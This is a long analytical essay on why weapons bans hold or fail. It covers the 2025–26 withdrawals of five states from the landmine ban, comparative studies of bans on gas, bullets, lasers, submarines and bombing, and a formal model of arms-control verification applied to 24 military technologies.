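On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security.

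| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce, in cooperation with Finland |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce one million |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce |

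Not long before, several of these armies had thought they did not need mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not consider them a critical capability. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the treaty in January 2024. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did little against mechanised infantry, minefields would have to be watched around the clock, and more efficient weapons could do the same job. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that the country could meet its military objectives without leaving the treaty.

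Three months later Estonia's defence minister recommended withdrawal. Politics is a likelier explanation than new lessons from the battlefield, because Russian minefields had already slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, before the Latvian and Estonian assessments. Early in 2025 European governments had new doubts about American protection, and leaving the treaty was a quick way to show Russia and their own voters that they were preparing to fight. Finland's review of the question remains secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its army had changed its view.

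The change was abrupt for governments that had long supported the ban. All five had voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines. In October 2024, Finland and the other Nordic countries urged every state to join the treaty without delay. Less than six months later, Finland's prime minister announced the plan to leave.

### Production and American policy

Finland finished destroying one million mines in 2015, and Poland finished destroying more than a million in 2016, according to an analysis on ReliefWeb. In October 2026 Finland announced plans to buy a million new ones from domestic factories. The price in Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) works out at €100 a mine. Finland and Poland together plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Brussels Signal (2025)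 reported that Lithuania would begin increasing production early in 2026.

These plans could change the market for mines as well as border defence. In 2025 Landmine Monitor listed twelve countries as producers, all of them outside the treaty, but only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Production inside the European Union would make mines look more respectable, and manufacturers that had filled their own army's order would have a reason to look for customers abroad.

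The United States had meanwhile broken its own export ban. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, the first US transfers since 1992. They contradicted the policy Biden had adopted two years earlier, and Ukraine had promised not to acquire such mines. Abramson expects the second Trump administration's policy to further complicate efforts against mines.

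### The casualty figures of November 2026

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, reports in its summary *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that this was the highest total since 2020 and 10 per cent more than in 2024. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country for the third year running, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602, ABC News reports.

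Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use explains much of the harm in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, but less of the worldwide increase. Casualties in Myanmar fell slightly from the year before, while Syria's rose by almost 600, about nine-tenths of the net rise worldwide. Syria's rise came mainly from civilians returning to land that armies had mined before Assad fell.

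Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a narrower count but a better measure of the ban's effect. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024, at 2,077. Armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, make many of these mines.

In 2025 deminers cleared about 163 square kilometres of land, 95 per cent of it in the treaty's member states, and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

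### Was the stigma weak, or did it fail only under threat?

On one reading, the stigma was always weak because the great powers stayed out of the treaty. Russia was free to keep its mines, so its neighbours had given up a weapon that their most likely enemy still had. They left when the danger grew. The United States supplied mines to a treaty member. Other members expressed regret but imposed no serious penalty, and Landmine Monitor calls the public reaction "relatively muted".

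The other reading is that the stigma held for most members, about 97 per cent of whom stayed, and weakened only where governments feared invasion. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and was among at least 22 members that voiced concern about the withdrawals. Fear of Russia was therefore not enough on its own to make a government leave.

The second reading fits the pattern of withdrawals better, but it overstates the ban's strength. Most members that stayed have no hostile army on their border and lose little by giving up landmines. Many countries with tense borders, including India, Pakistan and both Koreas, never joined. The treaty has therefore had few hard tests among its members, and it failed several of them. Stigma seems to have worked well on governments that felt fairly safe, including some that never joined. It did not outweigh the fear of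 invasion in Ukraine or in five other countries near Russia.

The next few years should help settle the question. If the stigma was weak all along, states far from Russia will start to leave the treaty, European factories will find buyers abroad, and the United States will use mines again in places where it has alternatives. If the stigma failed only under threat, the withdrawals should stop at or near five. Finland and Poland would keep their new mines in storage unless war came, and Ukraine would end its suspension and destroy its stocks after the fighting. The strongest evidence for this second explanation would be a country rejoining once it felt safe.

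### Durability of the landmine ban

Membership is still high, at 162 states, but the treaty has lost members for the first time and has never included the largest military powers.

Until 2022, restraint in war extended beyond the members of the Mine Ban Treaty, since even some non-members avoided anti-personnel mines. Restraint is now poor. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have all used the mines recently, as have armed groups in at least a dozen countries.

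Responses to violations have been mostly verbal. Many of the members that rejected Ukraine's suspension were helping it resist an invasion and had little desire to punish it. In 2024, as evidence grew that Ukraine was using mines, international donors gave it $252 million for clearance and related work, a third of what they gave worldwide.

The ban on landmines has not yet recovered. Russia breached it first, Ukraine followed, and countries at peace have made new plans to produce mines. The ban on gas recovered only after the First World War ended, and the mine ban can't be tested in a comparable way until the fighting in Ukraine stops.

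## Comparisons across many weapons bans

Price studied the history of one weapon, gas. A single history can show why a ban held or failed, but not whether the same explanation would apply to other weapons. Other scholars have therefore compared many weapons, including some that states tried and failed to limit. Two American lawyers published such comparisons in 2015, and Scharre and Lamberth built on both in 2022.

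All of them were thinking about autonomous weapons or military AI. Crootof, one of the lawyers, doubted that states would ban autonomous weapons. Watts, the other lawyer, reached a similar view about the near future in a follow-up article (2016, in *Autonomous weapons*).

### Three lists of factors

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveys about a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs. Watts thought legal principles such as unnecessary suffering too vague to predict which weapons states would agree to regulate, and looked for traits of the weapons themselves. Six seemed to matter:

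- Effectiveness makes states unwilling to give a weapon up, especially if it reaches enemies that other weapons can't. Incendiary weapons kill soldiers in bunkers, and armies may still use them against enemy troops despite long campaigns for a ban.
- Novelty has a mixed record. States banned gas shells before any army had them, but they resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment is how far armies have already built the weapon into their operations. Widely deployed weapons resist bans, though states sometimes accept rules on how to use them.
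- Medical compatibility is whether field hospitals can treat the wounds. States readily gave up fragments that X-rays can't show but have done little to limit ordinary shrapnel.
- Disruptiveness is the power to upset a military or social order. The crossbow threatened mounted nobles, and a medieval church council banned it without effect.
- Notoriety is public disgust with a weapon, whether people feel it instinctively or a campaign builds it up.

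Watts considers effectiveness probably the most important of the six. But landmines were effective and common, and campaigners still made them so notorious that many states banned them.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) examines nine weapons that people often cite in arguments about bans. Crootof counts a ban as successful if states adopt it and it limits use of the weapon. In Crootof's view, attempts to ban crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines and nuclear weapons failed, while the other five bans worked to some degree. From least to most clearly effective, those five are the bans on cluster munitions (which scatter many small bomblets), landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

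Crootof finds eight traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, is ineffective, or does a job that other weapons can do. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if earlier rules already cover the weapon or something like it, if the public is concerned, and if enough states commit to the ban, including those that make or use the weapon.

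Crootof gives these traits no numerical weights but treats some as more important than others. Campaigners say that almost every weapon they oppose causes unnecessary suffering, so that argument alone adds little to a ban's chances. Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only means of achieving certain goals. Crootof considers state commitment the best indicator of success, but it is nearly part of success itself and so explains little.

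Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. A limit is desirable when a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. Horror here includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. Whether a limit is feasible depends on how clear it is, whether armies can comply with it, whether states can check on one another, and how many states must take part. American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but only two governments had to agree, and the rules applied in peacetime.

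All three studies treat military value as the most important factor and give some weight to public revulsion. They differ on disruptive weapons. Watts finds that attempts to suppress such weapons nearly always fail, while Scharre and Lamberth count disruption as a reason for wanting limits. Both can be right, because states threatened by a new weapon want to ban it, while their rivals want to keep it.

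This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies share many cases and Scharre and Lamberth started from the two earlier lists. Watts also asks mainly which weapons states will agree to regulate, while Scharre and Lamberth ask whether a limit changes what states do. Watts recognises that states may readily regulate a weapon they would refuse to ban. For example, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the protocol on incendiary weapons had 116 parties in July 2024 and the one on blinding lasers had 110, but the incendiary protocol still lets armies use incendiary weapons against enemy soldiers.

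### Submarines and city bombing

An army can obey the bans on poison, gas, expanding bullets, blinding lasers and mines simply by not using those weapons. The limits on submarines and bombers, by contrast, let armed forces use them, but only in certain ways.

The law of naval war required a warship to warn an enemy merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for another crew. Britain made the problem worse by arming its merchant ships and telling their captains to ram or fire on submarines.

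Germany mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War and then began sinking merchant ships without warning. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests brought back some restraint, but Germany abandoned it in January 1917.

Governments restated the rules for submarines in 1930 and 1936, although the First World War had shown that submarines could hardly follow them. Nearly all the major naval powers accepted the rules, but Crootof notes that every state with submarines except Japan broke them in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

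Limits on bombing had a similar weakness. Draft rules of 1923 allowed attacks on military targets but prohibited bombing civilians to terrorise them. However, factories and railway stations stood inside cities, and bombs often missed. When war broke out in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

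Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that Poland's inability to retaliate mattered more. Germany at first held back against Britain. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began attacking military targets in German cities. Stray bombs that fell on London that August led to open attacks on civilians.

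Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference between gas and bombing with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies who can't negotiate are most likely to settle on a simple, conspicuous limit. "No gas" is such a limit, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, as did limits on bombing. Governments could also keep gas in depots under central control, whereas bomber crews could lose their way at night and hit the wrong target.

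These failures show that stigma, reciprocity and great-power support are not always enough, even together. We couldn't learn this from the five prohibitions alone. The public hated city bombing, Britain and Germany could retaliate against each other, and both had promised restraint, but the limits on bombing still failed. Those limits had no bright line, and they covered a weapon that both air forces thought valuable.

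Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines or military aircraft might have lasted longer. But when Britain proposed a submarine ban at the Washington conference of 1921–22, France and other countries refused. States accept a simple ban most easily when they can do without the weapon; otherwise they bargain for exceptions, which make the rule less clear. A ban's clear wording may therefore result partly from the weapon's low military value.

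### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than gas, yet no nuclear-armed state has accepted a ban on them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the weapons' decisive military value. The UN General Assembly called for their elimination in its first resolution, and campaigners have demanded it ever since. Horror and public pressure have not persuaded governments to disarm when they believe their survival depends on the weapon.

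No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even without a general ban. Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason, but nuclear states have also lost wars to countries without nuclear weapons and still not used their own. A weapon's high military value makes a ban on possessing it very hard to get, but states may still refrain from using it.

### Do failed early rules help later ones?

It is hard to regulate a weapon before armies have used it, because nobody knows how the technology will develop and campaigners have no victims to show the public. Campaigners can instead compare the weapon to an older one, as the ICRC did when it likened laser weapons to poison gas. Supporters of early rules say critics judge these rules too soon, since even a rule that fails can give later negotiators wording and arguments to build on.

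The best example is the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets. In 1898, members of the British parliament asked whether the dum-dum bullet violated it. The government could answer that the dum-dum did not explode, but it struggled to deny that the bullet broke the spirit of the declaration. At The Hague a year later, the president of the relevant commission answered British objections by noting that Britain had accepted similar language in 1868.

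Supporters also cite the law on aerial bombing. In 1899 states banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years, partly because they expected more accurate airships soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused the original ban but now wanted it renewed, because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. States still agreed that year to forbid the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered attacks from the air.

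The 1923 rules on air warfare never became a treaty, but the League of Nations relied on them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings. States finally agreed on treaty rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977.

The evidence is good for bullets, because the same governments were still arguing about the same text. It is weaker for bombing, because the destruction of cities in the Second World War might have led to the 1977 rules even without the earlier ones. Records showing that the negotiators of 1977 relied on the 1923 draft would help settle this. The later rules have also had limited success. Boillot (2025), in *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, describes a sharp rise in civilian harm from bombing and shelling in towns, and blames it largely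 on warring parties' disregard for the law.

Some early rules had little effect or even helped violators. Crootof finds that the general law of war and custom, rather than the rules of 1930 and 1936, now govern submarines in practice. The wording of the 1899 gas declaration gave Germany a legal excuse for its attack at Ypres.

The withdrawal of five governments from the mine ban is a harder problem for the view that rules build on one another and are rarely reversed. On this view, the ban should have been fairly secure because, although it was not an early rule, it built on two earlier protocols and had wide membership.

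Supporters of early rules could answer that law develops slowly and that these countries may return. They may be right, but if any failure can count as a step toward later success, no event could refute the theory. A fairer test would set a deadline, such as whether any of the five has rejoined within ten years of the end of the war in Ukraine.

### Scoring the five prohibitions

The table scores each prohibition on the seven features that may explain durability. A score of 2 means the feature was clearly present, 1 partly present and 0 absent. The scores are judgements about the year states adopted the main treaty: 1899 for poison and expanding bullets, 1993 for chemical weapons, 1995 for lasers and 1997 for landmines.

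| Feature | Poison | Expanding bullets | Chemical weapons | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military marginality | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Armies had good substitutes for poison and blinding lasers. Britain valued the dum-dum, and gas still worked against people without masks. Mines were a cheap way to hold a long front. |
| Stigma | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Hunters used expanding bullets without shame, and lasers had no victims yet. |
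| Verifiability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Only the chemical treaty has routine inspections. Investigators can examine a captured cartridge or a minefield, but a laser's intended purpose is hard to prove. |
| Great-power support | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Britain and the United States voted against the bullet ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban. |
| Bright line | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | The laser rule depends on what designers intended, and the legality of some mines depends on how soldiers set them off. |
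| Reciprocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Many armies could have answered the other weapons in kind, though the 1993 treaty forbids this for gas. Fear of an enemy's mines does not stop a defender from laying its own. |
| Early timing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No army had used blinding lasers in war, and few besides Britain's had used dum-dums. |
| How well the ban has lasted | Well | Well | Unevenly | Well, but with little testing | Poorly | Judged by membership, restraint in war, response to violations and recovery. |

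The scores add up to 4 for landmines and between 8 and 10 for each of the other four weapons. These totals separate the weakest ban from the rest, but they don't rank the others correctly. Chemical weapons have the highest total, although armies have broken that ban far more often than the one on expanding bullets. Adding the scores also treats every feature as equally important, which is unlikely to be right.

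The landmine ban ranks below the other four on three features: military marginality, great-power support and reciprocity. The five bans can't show which of these matters most, but the failed limits can. The great powers accepted the submarine rules and then broke them, so great-power support wasn't enough. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate, so reciprocity wasn't enough either. Submarines and bombers were both militarily valuable, so their failure is what we would expect if low military value makes a ban last. Military marginality is therefore the best single guide to whether a ban will last.

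Whether a ban lasts usually depends on how useful the weapon seems when an army is tempted to use it. Gas seemed far more useful in the trenches of 1915 than it had in 1899, and mines seemed more useful to Finland's government in 2025 than they had to its army in 2022. But Britain gave up a bullet it valued, and many countries gave up mines they could have used.

The seven features make 21 possible pairs. At least 15 of them would separate landmines from the other weapons simply because they include one or more of the three features on which landmines alone score 0. Separating landmines from the rest is therefore weak evidence for a pair unless it also fits other cases.

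Low military value and a bright line together best explain which limits held. The limit on gas held in the Second World War, when the rule was clear and gas had little military value, at least for mobile armies. Limits on submarines and city bombing had neither feature, and they failed. The limit on gas also failed in 1915, when gas seemed valuable and the rule had a loophole. Stigma and great-power support explain less, because limits on city bombing had both and still failed. For gas alone, a bright line and reciprocity explain more, because most victims of large gas attacks since 1918 could not retaliate in kind.

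### Testing the lists against later events

Crootof's ranking of weapons bans has held up well, but it was based on how effective the bans already seemed, so this mainly shows that weak bans stayed weak. The bans on cluster munitions and landmines ranked lowest of the five that worked to some degree, and both treaties have since lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 and the mine ban nine months later. The ban on blinding lasers ranked highest, and no army is known to have used such lasers in war.

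Watts's criteria also gave reason to worry about the mine ban. Mines were effective and widely deployed, so the ban depended heavily on their notoriety. It might therefore weaken if voters came to fear invasion more than mines. Watts did not draw this conclusion, and expected public opinion to become more influential.

Crootof recognised that a ban means little if the main producers and users don't join it, but also cited a 2014 American promise to stop producing mines as possible evidence that states can give up an effective weapon. American policy on mines has since reversed more than once.

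Scharre and Lamberth counted the mine ban among the complete bans that had largely succeeded, but their account of reciprocity gives the best warning that Russia's neighbours would withdraw from it. They argue that armies hold back in wartime because they fear enemy retaliation, not legal penalties. Russia never joined the mine ban, so the treaty gave its neighbours no assurance that Russia would hold back too.

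No one could have used any of the lists to predict which members would leave, or when, because their factors describe weapons and treaties, which were the same for Norway as for Finland. A better list would include how useful the weapon is to each member in the war it most fears.

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, drew a different lesson from landmines, arguing that regulation like the 1996 protocol would probably work better than a complete ban. The withdrawals somewhat support this, since Finland would have had less reason to leave a treaty that allowed fenced and marked minefields. But Russia belongs to the 1996 protocol, which has not restrained it in Ukraine.

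### Problems with comparing bans

These comparisons have too many possible explanations for so few cases. Crootof's original comparison covered only nine weapons. A later article, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015), merged the two lawyers' lists into twelve factors, including whether others can identify violations. With more factors than cases, a scholar can explain every past outcome and still predict the next one incorrectly.

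The authors also judged the factors after they knew the outcomes. Poison disrupted politics by killing rulers, so by Watts's theory it should have resisted regulation. Watts replies that poison was disruptive in politics but not in battle. That may be true, but nobody needed that distinction until poison failed to fit the theory. Crootof reports that many people attribute the chemical weapons ban to the weapons' low value to powerful states, but then uses the same ban to show that states can give up weapons that have proved useful.

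Armies also abandon weapons without any ban. Flechettes are small metal darts that a shell releases in large numbers. Attempts to ban them in the 1970s failed, partly because few armies used them and the United States wanted to keep them. The United States phased them out by the 1980s anyway, probably because cluster munitions had improved. If the ban had passed, people might now credit it with ending their use.

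Stigma and usefulness are also hard to separate. If stigma kept armies from preparing for gas warfare between the wars, as Price and Tannenwald argue, then gas had low military value partly because of the ban.

Surveys can separate the effect of a weapon's type from that of its effectiveness by describing imaginary attacks in which the two vary independently. Herzog (2026) reports in *Too Brutal for War* that Americans in such an experiment still relied heavily on the type of weapon. The respondents were members of the public, so the result may not apply to generals deciding how to fight.

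The best evidence about generals is what they thought of a weapon before it became disgraceful. This evidence exists for dum-dum bullets, but there is hardly any for blinding lasers.

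## Monitoring: a formal model and a study of 24 technologies

The comparisons of weapons bans treat verification as one factor among many, and several bans have lasted without it. In two studies, political scientists examine verification more closely to explain why rivals so often fail to agree to limit a weapon when doing so would save both of them money. They attribute much of this failure to what inspectors would see.

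In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals who can foresee where an arms race would leave them could agree on that outcome in advance and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state that means to comply can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect, so Coe and Vaynman ask why such a state would refuse.

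### The two states and their choices

In the model, state A worries that state B might build new weapons. In each period, A either acts against B or offers it a share of what they are disputing. Acting can mean war, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up by A. The model treats these alike because they all require some sacrifice from A and preserve its power relative to B.

If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. Rejecting it leads to conflict. If B accepts, it then chooses whether to spend money on arming. An attempt to arm may fail, but B can try again later. Once B succeeds, A finds out and must offer B more to keep the peace.

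Without a deal, B tries to arm whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. Both outcomes waste resources. Under a deal, B gives up arming, and in return A offers B better terms than it would otherwise get. B saves the money it would have spent on weapons, and A doesn't have to respond or risk facing a stronger B. If one state catches the other cheating, they go back to behaving as they would without a deal, or A attacks.

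A can sometimes catch cheating with its own spies and satellites, without B letting anyone in. Otherwise the deal requires B to cooperate, such as by allowing inspections or overflights or providing detailed reports. These help A detect banned weapons, but they may also show A where B's other forces are, how weak they are and how best to attack them.

### When no level of monitoring is acceptable

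Let τ be the chance that A detects an attempt to arm in a given period. If A's own intelligence is too weak, a deal is possible only when

τ_min ≤ τ_max

Here τ_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters B from cheating, and τ_max is the highest chance of detection at which A would still rather keep the deal than exploit what inspections reveal. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, inspections strict enough to reassure A are too dangerous for B.

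Two inequalities determine these limits. In slightly simplified notation, B does not cheat in secret if

δ(λ + (1 − λ)τ)S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation. N is what B gets once it is armed, P is what it gets if A catches and punishes it, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. S is the value the deal saves. B loses its reward from the deal if the attempt succeeds, which A always notices, or if it fails and A detects it. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones.

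For A to keep the deal as well, the following must hold:

F(τ) ≤ T − (λN + (1 − λ)V − k/δ)

T is the total value of what the two states are disputing, and F(τ) is what A would get by turning on B using everything the inspectors had learned. The expression in brackets is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where V is what B gets without a deal. B will not accept less than that, so A can keep at most the rest of T. If A would get more by turning on B, it breaks the deal.

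Suppose, for example, that the dispute is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, conflict leaves A with 60 and B with 30 and destroys the other 10. If B were armed, it would get 80. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 2 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Both states value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one.

- B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (80 − 30) − 2, or 2.5. To outweigh it, A must have about a 20 per cent chance of detecting an attempt.
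- The most A can keep under the deal is about 67, so inspections may raise what A would get from a conflict from 60 to 67 but no further.
- If satellites alone give A a 10 per cent chance of detection, a deal without inspections fails.
- If inspections raise the chance to 50 per cent and shift 3 points of a future conflict from B to A, a deal is possible, because A would get only 63 by turning on B.
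- If even the lightest inspections that reach 20 per cent would shift 8 points, A would get 68 by turning on B, and no deal is possible.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however fast B could arm and however much it would gain. This is because perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than having no deal, and both states would save money. So fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the analysis to two states that can both arm. In that version, the deal fails if inspections are too dangerous for either state.

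The model also implies that a complete ban on possession can be harder to monitor than a cap. A few hidden nuclear bombs would matter enormously if no one else had any, but much less if each side could keep a hundred. Scharre and Lamberth value complete bans for their clarity, but the clearer rule may sometimes be harder to verify. Bans on use mostly avoid this problem because armies break them in plain view.

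Coe and Vaynman assume that B wants to arm, since otherwise nobody would need a deal. Many long-lasting weapons bans may be close to the case they set aside, in which a state has little wish to arm. An army with no use for poisoned blades does not need inspections to make it comply with a ban on them. The model is therefore better at explaining why states fail to limit valuable weapons than why they keep bans on marginal ones. It also leaves out stigma. If stigma made arming less attractive, a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter B.

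### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to explain why. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, who lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

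This is a convincing account of Iraq's behaviour, but it doesn't prove Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that safer inspections would have prevented the war. The United States also wanted to remove Saddam and might have rejected any deal that left the regime in power.

Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. But airliner factories could soon switch to making bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Limits on aircraft and troops would therefore have required inspectors. Britain did not want them because they would discover how far its military stocks had fallen.

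The British evidence fits the model only loosely. Ministers worried that France would see Britain's weakness and stop trusting its promise of help against Germany. In the model, the danger is that a rival will use the information to attack or win an arms race, but France was a partner.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that inspection of armies and aircraft was technically possible, because British and French officials thought that Allied inspectors had successfully supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a less favourable account of those inspections. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and one firm produced artillery under cover of railway work. Germany also had to admit the inspectors because it had lost the war.

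The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side monitor the other without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe point instead to missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. A decade later, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. Both explanations can be right, because analysts needed good satellite photographs and a visible difference between missiles and space rockets.

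The best evidence for the model comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. These missiles sat on mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites, so both sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see too many American secrets.

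In the second round, American negotiators proposed access to a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspection methods had improved between the two rounds, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power. Still, the details of verification delayed the treaty even after the two governments had agreed how many missiles to give up.

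### Sorting 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and found 24. Several, such as rockets, changed character over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. It rates each on two qualities.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The rating depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it depends on the range of uses and the unit cost. In the earlier model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring, and high integration lowers the maximum, because inspectors of a widely used technology will also learn about many other things.

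The two ratings produce four cells:

| Type of technology | Episodes | What Vaynman and Volpe expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2: long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970 | The best prospects for agreement | Agreements in both |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | Almost none, with the Biological Weapons Convention as the exception |
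| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6: nuclear and chemical technology, biotechnology before 1953, early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles | Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on the other three |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16, including warships, aircraft, artillery, modern firearms, explosives and lasers | Some agreements, with little or no inspection | Many agreements, which relied on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections |

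Anti-satellite weapons show how hard it is to reach agreement in the dead zone. The superpowers tried to limit these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. By then, a spacecraft able to service satellites in orbit could also disable them, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. American officials thought that only inspections could settle such questions, but that inspections would reveal too much about other military satellites. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too.

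Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military and industrial sites, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but did not raise any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in showing the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

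The difference between the best and worst cells supports the theory, although together the two cells contain only seven episodes. The hard-to-distinguish, narrow-use cell is a weaker test because the theory allows both agreement and failure there. In the largest cell, Vaynman and Volpe treat airships, railcars and torpedoes as neutral evidence, because the victors in a war imposed the limits and technology may have mattered little.

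To its credit, the study left out components and general technologies such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would have fallen into the dead zone, so including them would have made the theory look stronger, even though states had little reason to limit them in the first place.

### Where the banned weapons fall

Military and civilian uses of chemical technology are hard to tell apart because ordinary factories can make dangerous chemicals. Civilian industry uses the technology widely, but chemical weapons have had a narrow military role, usually in the hands of special units. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this narrow role allowed states to accept the inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In their view, the Geneva Protocol avoided the problem in another way, by banning the use of gas but not its production, because use is much easier to observe.

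Lasers and conventional explosives, which include landmines, are easy to distinguish and widely used by both soldiers and civilians. Modern rifles are also easy to distinguish and common in armies, but they have few civilian uses. The bans on blinding lasers and landmines have no routine inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe say states monitor compliance by their own means. They count this as strong support for the theory, because intrusive inspections of such common technologies would expose many other secrets.

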